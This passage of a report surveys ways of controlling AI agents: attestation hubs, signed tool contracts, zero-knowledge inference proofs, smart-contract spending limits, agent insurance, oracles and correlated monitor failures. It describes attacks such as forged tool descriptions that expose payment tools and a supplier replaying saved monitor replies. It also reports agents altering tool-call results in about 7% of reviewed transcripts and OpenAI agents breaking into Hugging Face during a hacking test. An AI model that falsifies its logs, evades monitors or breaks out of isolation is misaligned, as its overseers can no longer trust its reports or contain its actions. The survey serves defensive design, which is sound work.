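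One of the paper's examples is an agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug in the United States.

1. The agent declares the action to a program called the hub, which alone can authorise it. The hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the statements it requires.
2. The agent contacts the patient-records system, a drug-interaction service and the registry of licences from the Drug Enforcement Administration. Each checks one condition and signs the result, the identifier and an expiry time.
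3. The hub verifies the signatures with keys that it registered beforehand. It rejects the request if a statement is missing, has expired or carries another identifier.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The patient must be at least 18, the interaction check must be clear, and the licence must be valid and cover that class of drug.
5. If the rule permits the prescription, the hub either issues it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It also records the evidence and the decision in a log that others can re-verify.

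The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the institutions' keys. The hub also signs a receipt for each completed action, and a later rule can require that receipt. For example, if the patient came from another hospital, the agent must show that an authorised release of her records came first.

A check on the tool call alone could not replace attestation, because a prescription can have the right format and a plausible dose even if nobody has looked for interactions with the patient's other medicines.

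The identifier prevents the agent from reusing an earlier clearance, but the signed statement should also describe the action in detail. In the paper's printed example, the drug-interaction service signs a statement that it found no problem and that the substance is controlled, without naming the drug, dose or patient. Unless the service gets those details from the hub, an agent could ask about one drug and prescribe another under the same identifier. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) ties each proof to a specific claim, a fresh random number, the action awaiting authorisation and the two agents involved. Its proofs also keep the underlying data private, so one agent could prove to another that a patient is an adult without sharing her date of birth.

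Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signature shows that the registry issued a statement, not that the statement is true, and a thief with the registry's key can issue others. A licence may also lapse after the registry has signed. A short expiry time reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. And an agent can meet every condition and still prescribe for a bad reason, as a doctor can.

The paper includes a prototype but no measurements of how long the agent takes to collect its evidence. Salfeld-Nebgen expects the effort to be worthwhile for high-stakes actions and possibly excessive for routine ones. Requiring three outside signatures for a 35-euro refund at the clinic would be too much.

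### Signed tool descriptions

Some gates decide which tools an agent may use by reading the tools' descriptions, so an attacker can change what a gate allows by editing a description, without touching the gate's code. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) studied this problem in Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method they had developed earlier. Each tool has a description called a "contract", whose main fields state what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate finds the lowest-cost sequence of tools that achieves the user's goal and shows the agent only the next one. It hides a high-risk tool until the authorisation is present. Even an agent that follows a planted instruction can't call a hidden tool.

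Suppose a user wants a summary of an email, which normally means reading the email and then summarising it. An attacker edits the payment tool's description to say that it has no requirements, produces a summary in one step and carries little risk. The gate then rates the payment tool as the easiest way to produce the summary and shows it to the agent. In a simulated registry of 100 tools, this attack exposed all eight high-risk tools that Iyer and Babu targeted. Lowering the risk label alone never exposed a tool that was irrelevant to the task, because the tool still did not appear to produce what the user wanted.

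Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks. It rejects descriptions from untrusted signers. It compares the important fields with a trusted signed copy and restores any that differ. After a tool runs, it compares the result with the declared effects and keeps anything undeclared out of the record that the gate uses. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded as they added each check.

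| Attack | No check | Signer | Signer and fields | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged shortcut from an untrusted signer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A trusted signer's description that claims too much | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A tool that does more than its description declares | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Iyer and Babu then let a simulated attacker try every combination of changes in their model, 256 for each of the eight tools. With one or two checks, the attacker exposed seven of the tools. The eighth didn't count because the task could legitimately authorise it. With all three checks, no combination worked. In tests on six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the forged shortcut always worked without ContractGuard and never worked with it.

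The zeros follow largely from the design. If ContractGuard restores every important field from a trusted copy, a forged field can't affect the gate. Testing six models adds little, since no model can call a tool it can't see. The exhaustive search was more informative because it exposed a fault in an earlier version that let an attacker keep a trusted signer's name on a description but delete the required authorisation. ContractGuard didn't reject any accurate descriptions, but the simulation didn't include the delay that signing and checking would add in a real service.

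The defence depends on the trusted copy. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that if an attacker replaces this copy or can forge a trusted signature, ContractGuard offers no protection and will restore the attacker's text. ContractGuard also preserves any mistake made by an honest signer. The check on results happens after the tool has run, so it can stop a false authorisation from giving access to further tools, but it can't recall a payment. Irreversible actions therefore need another check beforehand.

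### Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply, without revealing the model and without any trusted hardware. The guarantee rests on mathematics, and anyone can check it. Xia and colleagues describe the main parts:

1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It can't change the weights later without breaking the match.
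2. **Translation.** The prover rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime.
3. **Sumcheck.** Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. The claim that such a sum equals v can be written as

   Σ g(b) = v, summed over all b in {0, 1}ⁿ.

The sumcheck protocol checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so about a million terms require 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial. A false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction. For functions that are hard to express through addition and multiplication, the prover uses a lookup, which shows that every pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

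Verification takes between milliseconds and a few seconds in most of the systems Xia and colleagues reviewed. Producing the proof is expensive, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. These are figures reported by the systems' developers, on different hardware and under different conditions:

| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
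|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.3 s per token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and found that proving one layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. At 48 seconds per layer for 2,048 tokens, proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that proving a whole inference with the same system and model took 388 seconds. By comparison, a TEE added about a second to a chat reply.

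*DiFR* (2025) cites a much higher estimate, in which a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model needs about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving. This is too pessimistic for newer systems. Xia and colleagues note that a provider can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment, and that recent systems prove a whole answer at once instead of token by token. At its best speed for Gemma 3, DeepProve would take about 23 minutes to prove 2,000 tokens, but that model is roughly one-fiftieth the size.

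Attestable's reported 53 tokens per second would be fast enough for a chat, but the figure comes from the vendor's own early benchmarks. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that by 12 August 2026 the vendor had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat those benchmarks and had not said which proof system it uses.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes less computation but gives less certainty. The provider commits to the values computed inside the model and reveals only a sample of them, so a provider that cheats can escape detection if the sample misses the altered part. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and verification about 12, though each proof is around 3.4 megabytes.

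Even a full proof does not show that a reply is correct, because, as *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out, a model can carry out its computation faultlessly and still produce a false statement. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider can also choose weights that keep a model's advertised size but reduce its computation to that of a much smaller one, while the proof remains valid. The verifier therefore has to check that the published fingerprint belongs to a model somebody has tested, just as it must check which program a TEE's measurement belongs to.

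The clinic could prove only the check. The clinic's refund rule consists of a few comparisons and one addition, so proving it should take far less computation than proving everything the assistant computes. The dose monitor is harder to prove, because a monitor that judges meaning may itself be a large language model.

### Hardware, keys and missing statements

A TEE moves trust from the supplier to whoever makes and runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues, for example, trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from some TEEs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks remain outside the scope of Intel's protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigations because it also considered physical attacks out of scope, and that there was no evidence of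 attacks in the wild.

Physical access matters for attestation because the party under suspicion may own the machine. If the clinic's supplier keeps the server in its own office, it has the physical access that chip makers exclude from their guarantees. The insurer could instead require a server at a large cloud company. The cloud company would still have physical access, but it has little reason to help a supplier switch off a clinic's monitor.

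The signing keys also need protection. Anyone who obtains a valid key can sign attestations for programs that never ran, so the insurer needs an up-to-date list of keys that the hardware maker has withdrawn. With Jin and colleagues' system, users can verify an attestation offline, but an offline copy of that list may be weeks old.

Old signed statements can mislead even if nobody has stolen a key. For example, the supplier could run the approved monitor for a morning, save the signed replies to common questions, then switch the monitor off and send the saved replies when patients ask those questions again. To prevent this, the patient's software can add a fresh random number to each question and require the signed statement to include it.

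The list of approved programs can also be out of date. If testers discover that version 3 of the monitor misses doses written in words, every attestation from that version will still verify until the insurer removes its hash from the list. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* likewise makes the strength of the evidence depend on how recent the reference values are.

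The most serious gap is that attestation does not prove complete mediation, because each attestation covers only one reply or action. The supplier could run an attested assistant for the chat and a second, unmeasured program with its own key to the wallet. Every attestation from the chat would be genuine, but none would reveal the second program.

To close this gap, the wallet must reject any order without a valid attestation from the approved gate. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is in a similar position because it holds the passport and the fee. For conversation, the patient's app would have to block any reply without an attestation. The supplier can't be the one to enforce either rule, so someone else must control the wallet and the app, or the wallet's rules must run on a shared ledger that no single party can change.

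## Smart contracts: rules and penalties on a shared ledger

Suppose the clinic moves its refund money into a smart contract. When someone requests a payment, each computer that keeps a copy of the ledger runs the same program on the same data, and they record the payment only if their results match. Anyone with access to the ledger can also read the program and confirm that it accepts instructions only from the approved gate.

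A smart contract can stop an effect only if the effect has to pass through the ledger. This covers payments from the contract, deposits it holds, and permissions that other programs look up on the ledger. The contract can't stop a reply that gives a patient a dose, because the clinic's server sends the text straight to her phone, and a later ledger entry can't undo her having read it. It also can't protect money kept elsewhere, such as in a bank account the assistant can log in to.

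### The refund rule as a program

The clinic's contract might look like this. The amounts are in a euro stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for one euro.

```
spent = 0      day = today      paused = false
payees = addresses that the clinic's records system has added

refund(payee, amount):
    require the gate's key signed this request
    require paused = false
    require payee is in payees
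    require 0 < amount ≤ 50
    if today ≠ day: spent = 0, day = today
    require spent + amount ≤ 500
    spent = spent + amount
    send amount to payee

pause():   require a staff member's key;  paused = true
resume():  require the practice manager's key
           and the supplier's key;        paused = false
```

If any "require" line fails, the contract cancels the whole request and leaves everything as it was. Here are three requests on a day when the clinic has already refunded 430 euros:

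| Request | First line that fails | Result | Spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 euros to a listed patient | None | Pay | 465 |
| 20 euros to an address from a planted instruction | Payee list | Reject | 465 |
| 40 euros to a listed patient | Daily limit, since 465 + 40 = 505 | Reject | 465 |

If a receptionist then pauses the contract, even a 10-euro refund to a listed patient fails until both keyholders agree to resume. The ledger processes requests one at a time, so two refunds that arrive together can't both be approved using the total from before either was paid.

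The contract cannot verify whether a patient cancelled in time. It relies on the records system to add her address to the payee list only if she did, and on the gate to request the right amount. The list would offer no protection if the assistant could edit it.

On Ethereum, a large public ledger, whoever holds an ordinary account's private key controls the account, so an assistant with that key could spend everything in it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, describes ERC-4337, a standard that lets a program control the account instead. The assistant writes a structured request, and a service called a bundler packs it into a transaction with other requests. A shared contract then uses the account's program to validate the request and carries it out only if it passes. A third party can pay the transaction fee, so the assistant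 doesn't need money of its own.

The validation program can include lists of permitted functions, spending limits and temporary keys. Algithami warns that badly designed validation can give an agent nearly as much power as the private key would.

Another method, threshold signing, splits the key into shares held by several parties, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a signature. If the clinic makes its policy engine a required party, the engine can block a refund by withholding its share, but no refund can go out while the engine is down. If the other parties can reach the minimum without the engine, they can sign a refund that it has rejected.

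### Ledger approval for other actions

Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025), in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, propose ledger approval for actions that aren't payments. Their agents plan with GPT-4o-mini and submit each proposed action to a permissioned ledger, which only approved members can run. A smart contract then takes three steps:

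1. It rejects the proposal if the agent isn't on a list of authorised agents.
2. It looks up the policy for that action and rejects the proposal if the parameters fall outside the safe bounds.
3. It saves the proposal to the ledger and announces its approval.

A separate connector waits for the approval, calls the outside system and records a hash of the result. The researchers tested the design on health-monitoring alerts, restocking orders and changes to traffic signals. Over 50 trials, a decision took an average of 1.82 seconds, versus 1.42 seconds without the ledger. The contract blocked 14 unsafe actions that the system without it carried out. Throughput fell by about 18%, and requests began to queue with more than 50 agents.

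These trials support the claim about delay better than the claim about safety. The comparison system had no rules, so the 14 blocked actions show the value of checking bounds. An ordinary policy engine with the same bounds would have blocked them too. A ledger's advantage is that no single member can rewrite the rules or the history, but the researchers didn't report any attempt to do so. If one company ran all three computers that kept copies of the ledger, it could presumably rewrite both.

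All the outside services were simulations. A real traffic signal carries out any valid command it receives, and the contract doesn't control the signal as it controls money in a wallet. If the connector passed on a command the contract had rejected, or an agent had its own access to the signal, the light would change anyway. Complete mediation therefore depends on the connector and the signal's own access controls.

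### Verifiable Agent Insurance

A contract that can't block an action can still hold a deposit and pay it out afterwards. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built such a system. At the clinic, it might work as follows:

1. **Promise.** The supplier promises that the assistant will text only numbers in the booking records. It registers hashes of a checking program φ and its settings θ, names a payout p and puts a reserve R of at least p into escrow, a deposit that the contract controls.
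2. **Log.** Software around the model records the name, arguments and result of each tool call. After every record, it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the clinic. It also writes hashes to the ledger at intervals.
3. **Claim.** The clinic notices a text to a stranger and files a claim with a small bond. The contract sets p aside from the reserve.
4. **Verification.** The supplier has three days to send the log T and the settings to an independent verifier. The verifier compares them with the hashes and computes φ(T; θ), which always gives the same verdict for the same log and settings.
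5. **Payout.** If the log shows a violation, the clinic receives p and gets its bond back. If not, p returns to the reserve and the supplier keeps the bond.

A provider that withholds or alters the log pays the same penalty as if it had broken the promise. The researchers tested this by having a provider delete the record of a forbidden action from the log before committing it to the ledger. The user's claim succeeded only when the user had a signed hash.

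They have good reason not to accept an agent's own account as evidence. They cite METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, whose investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. But that finding also casts doubt on the insurance, which assumes that the agent can't change the logging software and that the supplier installed it correctly.

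The researchers measured how many of the runs containing violations could be detected by their checking programs. They used AgentDojo's planted instructions, customer-service tasks from τ³-bench (a newer version of τ²-bench) and office tasks from ClawsBench. For the last two, they also changed the surrounding software to record more, such as the user's approval of an exact action.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Detected with original logs | Detected with fuller logs |
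|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 427 of the 709 runs and whose original results also count in the last column. Without it, detection was 18% with the original logs and 59% with the fuller ones. AgentDojo's violations are also easier to specify. One promise forbade messages containing the exact phishing link used in an attack, which a real supplier wouldn't know in advance. A clinic's results would probably be closer to those for τ³-bench, whose assistant, like the clinic's, serves customers under a written policy.

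False alarms occurred in 6.7% of runs without a violation, or 7.4% with the fuller logs. The labels are uncertain because a majority vote of three language models determined which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs counted as violations. In a sample of 30 ClawsBench runs, people found five violations, only one of which the model vote had labeled as a violation.

### Promises in ordinary language

Most of the missed violations depended on something that users or agents expressed only in conversation. If a customer writes "yes, go ahead", a program that reads tool calls has no record of her consent. When the researchers added a step that asked for approval of the exact call, promises that used the recorded approval detected violations in 136 τ³-bench runs. Detecting other failures would require a trusted reader of the text. In 81 missed runs, the violation depended on whether the agent had told the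 customer something that came from neither the customer nor the agent's tools.

The same problem causes false alarms. In one task, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The program flagged the email because the address wasn't in the structured list of permitted recipients.

Even a rule about tool calls can be ambiguous. One ClawsBench policy required the agent to read a document before sharing it outside the company. A user named a file and asked the agent to share it with an outside colleague, and the agent shared it without opening it. The checking program counted a violation, but the three models that labelled the run didn't. Somebody has to settle such cases before writing the program, and the written promise may then differ from what the customer thought she was buying.

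Hua and colleagues therefore cover only objective promises, which a program can check against the log. Under this system, the supplier could insure the clinic against texts to strangers but couldn't insure a promise never to give medical advice.

### Compensation and prevention

Hua and colleagues describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that had its own wallet. A stranger asked it for about $320 worth of cryptocurrency, and it sent him all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. A spending limit in the wallet's contract would have blocked the transfer. With insurance, the transfer would still have gone through, and the insurer would then have paid a fixed sum, which might have been far less than the loss.

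Compensation suits losses that money can repair, such as the cost of phoning patients after a batch of false texts. A parent who has given her child a wrong dose needs the nurse's number immediately, and a payment a week later can't replace it.

A deposit can still prevent harm indirectly, because the supplier wants to keep it. Suppose the supplier would save s euros a month by using a cheaper monitor, which would cause n extra breaches, and the clinic could prove a share d of them. The deposit gives the supplier a reason to keep the better monitor if

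n × d × p > s.

If the cheaper monitor saves 200 euros and causes four extra breaches, and the clinic can prove half of them, the payout must be above 100 euros. If the clinic can prove only a fifth, as with the original τ³-bench logs, the payout must be above 250.

The reserve also has to be large enough to cover the claims. The contract pays for each broken promise at most once per session, so two hundred false texts in one session would lead to only one payout. If each text came from a different session and led to its own claim, a reserve of ten payouts would leave 190 claims waiting for new deposits. A dishonest supplier could even trigger violations in its own sessions and claim the reserve before its customers do, leaving them unpaid even though everyone could see on the ledger that the reserve was empty.

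### The oracle problem

The wallet contract can apply its daily limit without outside help, because it makes the payments and can add them up. A contract that penalises out-of-scope replies needs someone to report them. The argument for relying on it has three premises:

1. The contract pays out the deposit exactly when it receives a valid report of a breach.
2. Only the agreed reporter can submit a valid report.
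3. The reporter reports a breach exactly when an output was out of scope.

Therefore, the contract pays out the deposit exactly when an output was out of scope.

The shared ledger supports the first premise if the program has no bugs, and digital signatures support the second if nobody steals the reporter's key, but neither supports the third. The reporter, called an oracle, can be wrong, and the contract will still make payments based on its report. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) explains that a contract can't look up the answer itself because the computers that keep the ledger must all get the same result, and an outside website might answer each of them differently. Kota also cites losses of more than $400 million from 41 attacks on oracles in 2022.

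An AI judge is the cheapest oracle for questions of meaning. Kota asked three models 1,189 questions about the outcomes of real events, giving each model the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Three judges who were each right 82% of the time and erred independently would produce a correct majority in about 91% of cases. The models' vote was less accurate than that because they tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps partly because they read the same evidence. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, as confident but mistaken models persuaded others to change correct answers.

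However, when all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. This covered 47% of the questions, so the vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. If the clinic's disputes followed the same pattern, models could settle 47 out of 100 with about one mistake and pass the other 53 to a person. The models were small or dated, so newer ones would probably do better. But judging whether a reply counts as medical advice is a different task from finding out who won an election, so the clinic would have to measure the models' accuracy on it separately.

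An attested check solves the narrower problem of a reporter lying about the check's result. The supplier and the clinic can define a breach as "version 3 of this monitor flagged the reply", and attestation can then show that version 3 ran. For an objective promise, Hua and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which also prevents such lies and which the contract could verify without seeing the log. If the monitor misses a dose written in words, though, the contract will record no breach, which is correct under the agreed definition.

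People can interpret an unclear rule, but they need more time. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, uses an oracle called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and backs it with a bond, and the answer stands if nobody objects within a set period, usually between two hours and two days. Holders of UMA's token vote on disputed answers, which takes another 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the losing side forfeit part of their stake. According to Kota, only about 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute, so most need no vote. The system works only if somebody notices a false answer and has a reason to challenge it. A parent who receives a dose recommendation from the clinic's assistant may not know that the reply was out of scope.

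Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a prediction market on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. The market had more than $200 million in trading volume. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. Token holders decided it wasn't, and some traders complained that a few large holders had too much power.

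Wen and colleagues also asked models to decide 259 disputed markets, using only information from before each vote. The best model agreed with the voters in 89.6% of cases, but the voters may have been wrong, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers relied on instructions to keep the models from reading later news, which might have revealed the outcome.

In a sensible arrangement for the clinic, a program would decide claims about payments and recipients, models would decide small claims about wording if they all agreed, and an arbitrator both sides had named in advance would decide the rest. The arbitrator could be mistaken or biased, so the contract should hold the money for a few days to give either side time to appeal.

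### The DAO and the power to repair

Making a rule unchangeable also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake in it. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its withdrawal function sent an investor's money before reducing her balance. In June 2016, an attacker used a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the balance was reduced. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million at the time. To prevent this kind of attack, the clinic's program updates the day's total before it sends a payment.

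The DAO's program ran exactly as written, and the loss occurred because the written rule differed from the intended one. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted new software that moved the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the old ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) takes the episode as evidence that immutability depends on collective decisions when the stakes are high. But nobody will rewrite Ethereum to recover a clinic's 500 euros, so the clinic's contract needs to include a way to repair it from the start.

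A pause function gives the clinic time to make that repair, but somebody has to hold the key that triggers it. In 52 incidents with verified timings, Elem and Talmon found that fixed groups of keyholders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes. Councils with delegated powers took about 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Councils had a higher containment success rate than keyholders (54% compared with 38%), but there were only nine council cases, and the two groups dealt with different incidents.

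The researchers express the choice as an expected cost:

C + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B), summed over possible incidents h.

C is the standing cost of giving someone this power, including the risk of abuse and the loss of trust. T is the time until containment, D(h) is the damage per unit of time, and B is the disruption from the pause itself. Suppose a bug has a 2% chance each year of letting a thief take 100 euros a minute. A receptionist who pauses after 30 minutes limits the loss to 3,000 euros, and a council that takes 90 minutes limits it to 9,000. The faster option saves 120 euros a year on average, so it is worthwhile only if trusting one receptionist adds less than that to C.

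But if the wallet holds only 2,000 euros, the thief empties it in 20 minutes, before either would normally act. Keeping little money in the contract would therefore protect the clinic better than a faster pause would.

Some designers let the power to pause expire so that users can eventually rely on fixed rules. When an attacker exploited the trading system Balancer in November 2025, the team contained the loss in newer pools of money by pausing trading, but nobody could stop the theft from older pools because the period for pausing them had ended.

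An upgrade key is more dangerous than a pause key because its holder can replace the limits. A shared ledger makes such a change visible, but a thief could raise the limit and empty the wallet before anyone reacts. The clinic can require a 48-hour wait before any change that loosens a rule and let changes that tighten one take effect at once. The wait leaves time to stop a harmful change, provided that somebody watches the ledger and has the power to cancel pending changes. It would also delay repairs that loosen a rule, such as allowing refunds that a bug had blocked.

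Others may hold powers that the clinic's contract doesn't mention. The issuer of a stablecoin can often freeze tokens at a particular address. Elem and Talmon report that Tether, a large issuer, froze $182 million in January 2026. They also cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks, of which 16 had functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with minor changes.

### Fees, waiting and public records

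Each request to a public ledger incurs a fee. Hua and colleagues ran their insurance on Base, a cheaper network that settles its records on Ethereum. With their default settings, committing a session's log cost about half a US cent. Filing a claim cost another half cent on average, and recording a verdict cost about 0.2 cents. These fees would hardly matter for a 35-euro refund.

Waiting matters more. A new transaction first waits for a place on the ledger, and a reorganisation of the latest entries may then remove it. In the insurance trials, a record waited about 12 seconds on average before an entry on Base covered it. Much of this wait came from collecting records into batches, and the measurement ended at an early confirmation from Base, before the entry was final on Ethereum. The clinic's assistant should therefore tell a patient that her refund is on its way, and wait until the payment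 is final before saying that it has arrived.

After that, nobody can reverse the payment within the ledger's ordinary rules. If the clinic sends 35 euros to the wrong patient, it has to ask her to return the money. The clinic could hold each refund in the contract until the evening, as it might with ordinary payments, but patients would then wait longer for their money.

Public ledgers also show pending and completed transactions to everyone. Algithami warns that traders watch for valuable pending orders and place their own ahead of them. Traders would profit little from getting ahead of a refund, but the refund record is sensitive because anyone who learns which address belongs to a patient can see every payment she has received from the fertility clinic.

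Storing only hashes doesn't always keep the records private. If a record contains only a four-digit booking number and a whole amount up to 50 euros, there are about 500,000 possibilities, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the clinic keeps that number secret. A permissioned ledger restricts who can read the payments, but its few members could agree to rewrite it.

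### Which standards are in use

ERC-4337 already gives operators a common way to limit an agent's account. Two other standards cover payments between agents and how to decide whom to trust.

x402 lets an agent pay for each online purchase with a stablecoin. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, call it the most widely deployed protocol of its kind, with hundreds of millions of payments. They also show that the total says little about real demand. An interested party can create payments almost for free because an intermediary covers the fees, and nothing on the ledger shows who controls the accounts on either side.

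ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum in January 2026, provides registries for agents' identities, reputations and independent checks. Xiong, Li and colleagues studied its use on Ethereum and two other ledgers until 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the ledger, had a valid description and at least one working service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being fake accounts under common control. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two ledgers, so the clinic shouldn't choose a supplier by its reputation score.

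*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that such records are still useful for checking specific claims, such as whether a payment took place. It also proposes that an agent's identity include its operator, software version, wallet authority and permitted tasks, which is roughly what the clinic's insurer wants to know.

ERC-8004's Validation Registry is the part of the standard most relevant to a control layer. It would hold verdicts from attested checks and zero-knowledge proofs for other contracts to read. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on any of the three ledgers. At least at that time, a clinic that wanted its supplier's deposit to depend on an attested monitor would have had to build the connection itself.

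## How the layers fail together

Suppose the clinic installs everything described so far: a policy engine, a monitor, a breaker, attestations and a contract that holds the refund money. The clinic can multiply their miss rates and conclude that almost nothing gets through only if the devices fail for unrelated reasons.

### Layered defence in a market of agents

Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) proposes an ambitious scheme of this kind. It argues that human-level general ability may first appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills. In its example, one agent collects market news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third analyses trends and a coordinator writes the financial report, which none of them could produce alone. Checking each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so the proposal also puts controls on the market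 where agents trade work.

In such a market, the agent that reads filings would register that role and get access only to the data and tools the role needs. A smart contract would hold the agent's fee until an AI judge confirmed that the work met the agreed constraints. A circuit breaker would monitor for anomalies such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. It could slow a few agents or pause all non-essential activity, and full operation would resume only after an analysis of the anomaly.

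These market rules are one of four layers. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring with human overseers, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. The researchers don't expect any single measure to be enough, but they expect the combination to be robust if its components' failures are "largely uncorrelated". They report no trials and acknowledge that many of the measures still need development.

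Parts of the scheme could easily break that condition. The paper notes that the agents may be copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to work together. If the judge is another copy, it will probably accept many of the agents' mistakes. The paper proposes that independent bodies provide the judges, but two such bodies can still rent the same model.

### What a second check adds

The share of violations that two checks both miss is

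P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed).

Suppose each check misses 5% of violations. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 5% of what the first let through, so together they miss 0.25%. If the second check misses 60% of what the first let through, together they miss 3%, which is twelve times as much. For the company whose assistants produce 1,000 out-of-scope outputs a day, the results would be:

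| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Misses per day | Chance that at least one of 100 violations gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 15% | 0.75% | 7.5 | 53% |
| 60% | 3% | 30 | 95% |
| 100% | 5% | 50 | 99% |

Even an overlap of 15%, which sounds small, triples the number of misses.

Overlap can arise without any connection between the checks, simply because some violations are harder to catch than others. Suppose one forbidden reply in twenty writes the dose in words, such as "two and a half spoonfuls". Each check misses 80% of these and 1% of the rest, so each misses about 5% overall. Even if the checks err independently within each group, both miss

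0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.01² ≈ 3.2%.

A third check with the same weakness would lower this only to about 2.6%, while one that also missed 5%, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 0.16%. So the clinic would gain more from a short program that looks for number words next to units than from another language model.

An operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on human-labelled violations, but this requires a large sample. Out of 1,000 violations, the first check would miss about 50. If the second check missed 30 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap would still run from roughly 46% to 73%.

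### Shared models, scopes and operators

If the clinic's assistant and its monitor use the same underlying model, the monitor may treat a dose as a harmless detail for the same reason the assistant does. Giving the monitor a different prompt changes its instructions but not what it learned in training. Different models can also share mistakes, as the three models in Kota's tests did. Checks with different inputs, such as Anthropic's probe and classifier, are more promising.

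A gap in the written scope affects every layer that enforces that scope. The policy engine and the monitor would both let the man with chest pain book tomorrow's slot, and an attestation would correctly show that both checks ran. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the second check catches nothing that the first missed. More layers can't help unless somebody writes one of them from a different source, such as a nurse's list of emergencies.

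The layers can also fail together because they share an operator. If the clinic's supplier runs the gate, the monitor and the breaker from one administrator account, anyone who steals that password can switch off all three. *Distributional AGI Safety* recognises this danger in its own design, which needs some central infrastructure to enforce the rules. Whoever gains control of that infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them against the market's participants.

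### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to tasks in a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report that August. The company had run the test in an environment meant to be isolated. It had left out the classifiers that protect its public products to measure what the models could do without them, so the test depended heavily on isolation.

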